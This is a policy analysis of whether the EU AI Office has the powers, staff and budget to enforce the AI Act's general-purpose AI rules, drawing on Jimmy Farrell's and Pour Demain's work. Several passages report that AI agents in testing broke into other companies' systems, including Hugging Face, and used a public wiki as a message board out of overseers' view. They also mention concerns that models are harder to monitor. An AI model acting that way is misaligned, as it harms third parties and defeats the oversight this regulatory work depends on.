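# Jimmy Farrell on the EU AI Office's Capacity to Enforce the Rules for General-Purpose AI

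## Jimmy Farrell and the EU rules for general-purpose AI models

Jimmy Farrell is EU AI policy co-lead at Pour Demain, a technology policy think tank. He discusses the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which came into force in August 2024. One part of the Act governs general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The duties fall on the provider, the company or other body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the GPAI rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). No national regulator can take over if the Office lacks staff, expertise or money.

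Before Pour Demain, Farrell worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee. He has also worked on digital and fintech policy in public affairs consultancy, close to industry. He holds degrees in economics and public policy from Erasmus University Rotterdam. The OECD lists him as a civil society member of its Expert Group on AI Incidents, and the online publication Tech Policy Press lists him as a contributor.

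Farrell has published little about the AI Office under his own name. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* (Farrell and Shamir, 2024) certainly carries his name, and explains how providers were to get detailed instructions for meeting their new duties. The edition of 30 October 2024 lists Afek Shamir, then a fellow at Pour Demain, as co-author. The guide is an explainer with a few judgements and one openly speculative point, and it does not criticise the AI Office's staffing or budget. Pour Demain made that criticism as an organisation, in a report that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites under the think tank's name. Farrell may have signed other pieces, but the guide is the strongest evidence for attributing any view of these rules to him personally.

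### What providers must do

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must write technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content used in training.

Article 55 adds duties for GPAI models with systemic risk, the Act's stricter class for the most capable models. Farrell and Shamir list four: evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting serious incidents and any corrective measures, and protecting the model with adequate cybersecurity. Providers of these models must also notify the European Commission, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

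Supervisors need different levels of technical knowledge to enforce the two articles. An official can see fairly quickly whether a copyright policy or a training summary exists, even if judging its quality takes longer. But deciding whether a provider has used "state-of-the-art" methods to test a model for dangerous capabilities takes technical judgement from the start, and the official needs to know roughly what the provider's engineers know.

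### The Code of Practice

Neither article specifies how much testing is enough. EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies negotiate. Farrell and Shamir wrote that this usually takes up to three years, and expected it to take longer for a subject as technical as GPAI. When they wrote, the Commission had not yet drafted a request for GPAI standards. To cover the gap, Article 56 of the Act provides for the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply until standards arrive. Farrell and Shamir expected the Code to become the basis for those standards, which would give its wording lasting influence.

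They describe how the Commission began the drafting of the Code by calling for participants and running a public consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024. Participants then split into four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on identifying and assessing systemic risks, one on technical mitigation, and one on providers' internal risk management. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chaired the group on mitigation. The plan was for three drafting rounds over nine months, with separate workshops for model providers and chairs. The Commission justified this extra access by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code, and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with everyone else.

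Farrell and Shamir report that the chairs and vice-chairs worked unpaid, to protect their independence, and that a consortium of consultancies provided logistical and administrative support alongside the AI Office. They draw no conclusion about capacity from this, but it means the new regulator relied heavily on volunteers and contractors for its main compliance tool. That was a sensible way to get expertise quickly, but it is harder to do for supervision, which is confidential and does not end after nine months.

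The Code was finished ten weeks after the 1 May 2025 deadline given in the guide. Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began.

Both industry and civil society criticised the Code. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the technology trade association CCIA had complained of "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, wrote that successive drafts had already weakened the Code substantially and that civil society never got the kind of workshops that providers had. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that took part in the drafting, so this is a participant's account,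 though the provider-only workshops are a matter of record. The article also reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI developers, had itself acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry best practice, which makes the complaint about burden look weaker.

The final Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. A provider may sign some chapters and decline others, but it loses the benefit of the Code for those it declines.

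The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and they may also face lower fines. Farrell and Shamir overstated the benefit when they wrote that following the Code would give providers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the regulator would take compliance as given unless shown otherwise. Signing creates no automatic presumption, because the Code is not a harmonised standard, as the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) makes clear. Providers that do not sign must show by other means that they meet Articles 53 and 55, for instance with an analysis of the gaps between the Code and their own practice, and should expect closer scrutiny.

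Farrell and Shamir anticipated this, warning that the alternative route could be "more burdensome and time-consuming". They cited X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's code on disinformation, after which the Commission insisted on compliance by other means. They describe the Code as one of the Act's most important enforcement mechanisms, which is a strong claim for a voluntary document but turned out to be close to the Commission's own approach. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. That simplifies the AI Office's task, since its staff can compare a provider's conduct with written commitments instead of working out from first principles what Article 55 requires. For the safety chapter, they will still have to read risk assessments and test results closely to make that comparison.

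In their guide, Farrell and Shamir guessed that a permanent taskforce of signatories and oversight bodies might review and adapt the Code. Signatories have since formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office. Its stated purpose is to help them apply the Code coherently, which is narrower than the role Farrell and Shamir suggested.

### Which models the rules cover

The Code is for providers that already know the rules apply to them. To clarify who those providers are, the European Commission issued its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, but that they set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will guide its enforcement. The overview dated 30 July 2025 on the website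 EU Artificial Intelligence Act has no byline, so it should not be attributed to Farrell or Pour Demain.

The guidelines classify models mainly by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A model counts as a GPAI model if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Specialised models, such as those that only transcribe speech or forecast the weather, do not count even above that threshold because they lack the required generality. Above 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the systemic-risk class.

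A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

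6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three and a half times the systemic-risk threshold. Under the guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30 per cent. Even if the true figure were 30 per cent lower, at about 2.5 × 10^25, the model would still be well over the threshold. It would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training. A model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 and count as a GPAI model.

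The formula can undercount compute for the higher threshold. Providers must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate artificial training data, even if they later discarded that data. They may leave out compute used for failed experiments and for evaluating the model.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after it reaches 10^25 operations or can reasonably foresee reaching them. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so for the model above the two weeks would probably start before training. The provider may contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but the systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also place a model in the stricter class on its own initiative, including after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts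 who advise the AI Office. A provider can ask for reassessment six months after designation, and once more six months after that.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires, so the AI Office will deal with a modest number of model developers rather than every firm that adapts a model. Open-source providers get some relief from the documentation duties if they do not make money from the model and it poses no systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

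The first sorting of models takes the AI Office little work, because providers do the calculations and report themselves. Disputed cases take more work, because the Commission has to give reasons for rejecting a rebuttal, and someone there must understand the benchmark results well enough to write them.

### The year between duties and powers

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the market from that day on. The AI Office's powers to enforce them, including fines, began a year later, on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change that date, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Leading developers replace their models so often that the 2027 deadline probably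 matters most for older models still used in other companies' products.

For a year, then, providers had legal duties that the AI Office could not enforce. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act's staggered timeframe might be more fiction than reality*, pointed this out in March 2025, calling the rules "toothless" until August 2026 and questioning the rush to finish the Code. Caroli and Uuk were less critical that July. They expected signatories to get time to put the Code into practice and other providers to explain their methods to the regulator in "a dialogue, before it becomes an investigation", with fines for clear breaches only a year later. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* said the Commission was lenient because it wanted companies to sign, and had floated a grace period in private meetings with them.

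These accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Bertuzzi was right about the AI Office's formal powers, and dialogue can still be useful to a regulator that is learning how to do its job. But a provider that preferred not to talk faced little risk before August 2026.

Farrell's guide does not discuss that year, so it cannot be cited as a defence or a criticism of the delay. He and Shamir describe the GPAI duties as "enforceable" from August 2025 and do not mention that the enforcement powers start later, which is a small slip in an introductory text. Their footnote cites Article 113(b) of the Act, which starts the duties in August 2025 but expressly delays the article on fines.

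Bertuzzi had questioned the rush to finish the Code. But Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the members of the European Parliament who co-chair its working group on implementing the Act, welcomed the Code as timely, practical and a first step in managing the risks of powerful models, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

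## What the AI Office may do to enforce the rules, and what it has done

The AI Office can demand information from GPAI providers, evaluate their models itself, and order providers to change their practices or take a model off the market. The Commission can fine a provider that resists. Lawfare describes the Office's three powers as a sequence of escalating steps. Four months after the powers took effect, the Office had publicly used only its power to demand information.

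### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Office can require any GPAI provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on its models and other evidence of compliance. This is the easiest power to use because the Office does not need to suspect a breach, though it must state a purpose and set a deadline.

A provider can still slow the process by ignoring a request, because the Commission must send another before it can fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission can also fine a company for false, incomplete or misleading replies. The bigger weakness is that the Office learns only what the company has recorded and chosen to describe. *Brussels responds to explosion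 of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, which could help where written records are incomplete.

### Evaluating a model

Article 92 allows the Office to test a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board. It can then request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

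Before asking for access to a model, the Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider explains its internal testing and safeguards. This may settle the matter without an evaluation, but it may also take months.

A provider that refuses access to its model risks a fine, but a fine does not give evaluators that access. Even with access, the Office needs people who can design tests for a system that its own developers do not fully understand. According to Lawfare, very few outside evaluators are qualified to do this.

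### Orders and binding commitments

Under Article 93 the Office can order a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order mitigation only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Evaluation is therefore the most important step for safety, because without one the Office can collect documents about a dangerous model but cannot order the provider to mitigate the danger.

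The Office may also hold a structured dialogue first here. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies often offer remedies to end a case without a finding that they broke the rules. Accepting commitments is quicker than imposing a contested order, and the provider knows its own systems better than any official does. But the Commission has to be able to tell a useful commitment from a vague one, and it will be under pressure to accept whatever ends the case.

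### Fines

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion.

Lawfare gives a lower ceiling, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model. That appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 has a single ceiling, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* also applies the 3 per cent figure to failure to comply with requests for information or evaluation. A lower ceiling might make it cheaper for a provider to refuse access than to let the Office discover a breach.

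To fine a provider, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then review the fine. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

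### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. The panel had held its first meeting by the start of August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel advises the AI Office and any national authorities that ask for help.

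The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert under Article 90. The panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but has not been placed there. The alert must identify a contact point at the provider, set out the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board and may use any of its powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to. The panel does not appear to have made any alert public by early December 2026.

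The panel can give the Office technical judgement, and the Commission would find it awkward to ignore a reasoned warning from independent scientists. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, and the Office can appoint individual members to carry out evaluations. The panel cannot itself compel a provider to answer questions, open an investigation, order a recall or impose a fine. Its 60 members are outside advisers and will not replace full-time staff who follow the same models from month to month. Farrell does not appear to have published anything on the panel.

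The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, to support its testing and evaluation. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on a GPAI model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules.

### How the Digital Omnibus widened the remit

All of these powers concern models. The Act treats AI systems, the finished products that people use, separately. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. National authorities supervise most systems, but the original Act gave the AI Office some role where the same company makes both the system and the model. The Digital Omnibus turned this role into sole authority, with its own enforcement tools, and extended it to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

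The Office now supervises a developer's own chatbot and an assistant that a large social network builds into its service. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model still answers to a national authority. Under the May 2026 deal, national authorities also keep supervision of some sensitive areas, including law enforcement and border management, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI*.

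Several member states, including Italy and Germany, objected that centralisation would undermine national regulators, according to MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*. They had a point, since a regulator that receives complaints about a popular chatbot in its own country now has to leave the case to Brussels. But many governments had been slow to set up regulators at all. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them. The list may have lagged behind actual appointments, but it does not suggest that national authorities were ready to supervise the largest AI companies.

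Despite the objections, the European Parliament passed the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Office's new competence over systems began on 2 August, the same day as its powers over models.

### The first year and the trouble over Mythos

Before August 2026 the Office worked mainly through what it calls technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges in which providers explain how they assess and reduce risks. These are separate from the structured dialogues of Articles 92 and 93, and the Office could hold them without formal powers. The European Commission calls the technical dialogues a "first tool of choice" on its AI Act Service Desk website. It says the Office will continue and, if anything, intensify them, and will use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient.

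The EU's attempts to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, show how much a regulator can achieve by asking. In spring 2026 Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying the Commission would "ensure" access to Mythos, if needed, once the Office's powers began. By 11 May OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model, while talks with Anthropic were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings, according to Sharecast News (2026). Later that month Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

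At the end of July the Office and its outside evaluators were still struggling to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. By then the Commission had promised a blueprint for structured access. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing them.

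The EU got access about four months after the talks became public. It is hard to tell whether the new powers helped. Regnier had openly linked access to August, and a company that expects a formal demand has a reason to agree to an informal request. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did the testing rather than the AI Office, and its tests are not an Article 92 evaluation on which the Office could base an order.

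### What the Commission knew in July

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic soon reported that its own models had done the same to three organisations.

Commission officials told Reuters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The dialogues therefore seem to have given at least the Commission an early warning. Brando Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", which may well be true of him and other members of Parliament, but others have repeated the remark as if it described the whole EU.

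They did not give the AI Office an independent view of what had happened. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a small-business association, noted in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything known about the OpenAI incident came from OpenAI, although Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by itself. A regulator that learns of an incident early but has only the company's account still cannot judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

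### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

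Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week. The safety questions covered how companies protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose those that had not published the required training summary or had not answered its informal questions.

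Virkkunen said that some providers had not received a safety request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

That month it had another incident to deal with. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. But the duty covers only incidents that cause certain kinds of harm, such as damage to health, rights or property. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that there is no obvious deadline for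 reporting unintended model behaviour that causes no measurable harm.

On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission's next known step was a demand for information. Virkkunen said in an interview published on 12 October that the Commission had sent it to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported. The Office had decided that the documents the two American companies volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

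In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had announced no formal investigation, Article 92 evaluation, order or fine against a GPAI provider.

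### Whether the Act covers the incidents

Article 2(8) of the Act will be a legal obstacle to any case over the summer's incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for that reason. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers have questioned the Act's reach.

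The Commission could reply in two ways. First, one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out, so OpenAI had duties for at least that model. Second, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which sounds like the second argument.

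The argument looks fairly strong for the released model but much weaker for one that never reached the market. The summer's incidents happened during tests, and if the courts accept the exemption in full, the Office will have no authority over an unreleased model while its developer is testing it.

### Early action or more dialogue

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. Press accounts of the letter mention think tanks, members of Parliament and dozens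 of experts, but not Farrell or Pour Demain, so the letter cannot be taken as evidence of their views.

Lawfare makes a similar argument using the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but companies that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously. The comparison is limited because the officials who enforced that law had more colleagues and years of experience with competition cases.

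A Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission received early notice of the July incidents through dialogue, which may also have helped with access to Mythos. Dialogue is also cheaper than litigation, and companies may speak more freely when they are not preparing a defence.

But formal requests need not replace informal talks. A formal request is not an accusation, and it makes a misleading answer punishable, which an informal conversation does not. Lawfare suggested sending routine requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice from the start. The Commission instead began mainly with companies that were not already talking to it. That rewards cooperation, but it also seems to have delayed formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents until October, when the Office found their voluntary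 answers inadequate. Routine requests to every signatory would have avoided that delay without ending the dialogue.

Pour Demain has since led an open letter to the European Council, the heads of the EU's governments, with The Future Society and CeSIA, two other AI policy groups. Uuk summarised the letter on 24 November. The signatories call for the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about themselves, including how much compute they use and how their models perform in tests. To check test results independently, the Office would need staff who can run the tests and access to the models.

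## Whether the AI Office has enough staff, expertise and money

By May 2026, before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, Pour Demain had reported that the Office's projected staff and budget appeared inadequate for enforcement, according to Lawfare. The think tank recommended having at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030.

The figure of 160 is hard to judge because Lawfare's one-sentence summary of the report omits how Pour Demain estimated the Office's workload. A regulator that mainly reads documents needs far fewer people than one that tests every major model itself.

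The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice also questioned whether the EU had the resources to enforce it, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

### How far the Office is from 160

The Commission planned in early 2024 to hire about 100 people for the new Office, according to *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024). By that December it had about 85, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who followed the Act's negotiation for his political group, complained that the Commission had promised 80 additional staff for the Act a year earlier but seemed to have spread them over other tasks, such as international coordination.

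By late 2025 the European Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, against a goal of 140 full-time posts. In July 2026 it had 145, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The remaining staff, about half, did the Office's other work, including supporting AI research and innovation.

Counts of the safety staff vary, but not by enough to change the overall assessment much. The Next Web gave 36 at the end of July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had told Parliament the safety unit had more than 40. The counts are from different dates and may treat temporary staff differently.

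The Office also plans to add 38 people, which happens to be the number who already worked on safety. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the new staff would monitor AI companies, but the posts were still a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. How close they would bring the Office to Pour Demain's target depends on who counts as a GPAI supervisor. The safety staff clearly count, but the compliance staff are harder to classify because they also work on other parts of the Act.

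| Staff counted | Number | Short of 160 by |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff only | 38 | 122 |
| Safety staff and all 38 new posts | 76 | 84 |
| Safety and compliance staff | 72 | 88 |
| Safety and compliance staff and all 38 new posts | 110 | 50 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission planned to add more than 50 staff to the Office under the Digital Omnibus, which gives the Office many AI systems to supervise as well as models. The 38 posts seem likely to come from that plan. If they do, some of the recruits will work on systems, and the shortfall in GPAI supervision will be well above 50.

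Pour Demain's target looks modest, even if meeting it takes 88 more people. The Office grew by about 60 people in the 19 months to July 2026, or roughly three a month. At that pace, it could add 88 in a little over two years if all the added staff worked on GPAI supervision. The target date looks late for a regulator whose powers began in August 2026.

The Office has started recruiting. The news site Forkast reported a call for about 40 contract agents, including technology specialists, legal officers and paralegals, with a deadline of 8 September. It put the resulting total at about 165, which seems too low, since the newer count of 145 plus the 38 posts makes 183. Forkast may have added 40 to the older count of 125. It is unclear whether the 2027 budget pays for all 38 posts. People who applied in September are unlikely to have made much difference by December.

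### Why specialists are hard to hire

The Office's job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025). EU staff pay very little tax, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs Parliament's working group on the Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn.

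Hiring also takes months, so a specialist with several offers may well accept another before the Commission decides. The Office was also slow to advertise. Voss noted that it called for technology specialists in March 2024 but did not publish its first call for legal and policy staff until that December.

The EU normally hires only citizens of its member states. That excludes most American and Chinese researchers and, since Brexit, most British ones, although Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI testers are based in London. EU citizens working in London can still apply, but they would have to move to Brussels and probably take a pay cut.

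The Office most needs specialists who can evaluate AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Agents were at the centre of the summer's incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that few such specialists exist because the technology is so new. National authorities need them too, so when the Office hires one, a national authority may be left short.

Members of Parliament have pressed the Commission on the AI Office's expertise. Five of them wrote a letter about the Office's capacity on 18 May 2026, and Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, asked whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules after the revelations about Mythos. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

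That is a reasonable answer on Mythos, whose main danger is its skill at hacking, but it is less reassuring about the other risks that Article 55 covers. Someone who can judge whether a model helps an attacker break into a network may know little about biological weapons, or about how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. People with a technical background may also never have trained or tested a frontier model.

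One way to attract specialists is to hire a scientist they respect. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the Commission should choose the Office's lead scientific adviser from outside its own staff, because that person would strongly influence hiring. The Commission did so, appointing Alessandro Abate of Oxford. It is too early to tell whether his appointment has made recruitment easier.

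### What more money would buy

The 160 people in Pour Demain's target would together earn about $19 million a year at the top of the advertised pay range. Doubling that to cover pensions, offices and other overheads gives about $38 million. Computing power, testing software and outside evaluators would cost extra.

Transformer put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with £100 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The British sum was about two and a half times as large at the exchange rate of the time, though the two amounts may cover different periods.

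The Commission has repeatedly drawn on the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, to pay for the Office. Several governments questioned this in 2024, according to minutes that Kroet saw. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would move another €12 million from the programme for the Office's expansion under the Digital Omnibus. Digital Europe also supports supercomputing, cybersecurity and digital skills, so the Office competes for money with projects that many governments find more attractive than supervision.

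Part of the budget pays for outside expertise. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help the Office monitor GPAI models. Contractors can pay market salaries and employ people of any nationality, which avoids two of the Office's biggest recruitment problems. The Scientific Panel provides more outside advice.

But contractors cannot replace competent staff. Someone at the Office has to decide what to test, notice when a result looks wrong and defend the conclusion against the provider's engineers. Good evaluators are also scarce outside government, and many work for AI companies, so conflicts of interest are likely.

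### Comparisons with the UK and the Digital Services Act

Voss wrote in December 2024 that the UK institute had more than 150 staff, five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, even though the UK had no AI law to implement. His ratio compares everyone at the institute with the 30 people who worked on the AI Act. The Office had 85 people in total at the time, and the institute had less than twice that number.

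Still, the institute works only on advanced AI, while much of the Office does not. The Office had 38 safety staff in July 2026, about a quarter of the institute's staff in 2024.

The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or order it to hand over a model, and it relies on developers to cooperate. It also doesn't need lawyers to prepare decisions that will survive in court, so it can put more effort into research and testing. The Office needs both lawyers and technical staff, which makes the comparison worse for the EU than it looks from the raw numbers. But British experience gives a small regulator some hope. Developers have let the institute test their models though no law requires it, partly because competent testers find problems that the developers want to fix.

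The Digital Services Act is a closer comparison because the Commission enforces that law itself. Virkkunen had promised 200 staff for it by the end of 2025, and Voss wanted the AI Office to have more than 200 by the same date in units A2 and A3, which handle compliance and safety. Those units had 72 people in July 2026, about a third of the number he wanted.

The AI Office may not need as large a team as the one enforcing the Digital Services Act, which covers more than 20 very large platforms and search engines. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. But models may be harder to check. An official can see much of what a platform does by using it, and can ask for data on the rest, while a dangerous ability in an AI model may stay hidden until someone designs the right test.

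### What a small team can do

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks, using the staff it already had. This suggests that staff numbers were not the main obstacle to using its simplest power. Sending the same questions to many companies takes little extra work, but reading the replies takes more, and that work grows with every company that answers.

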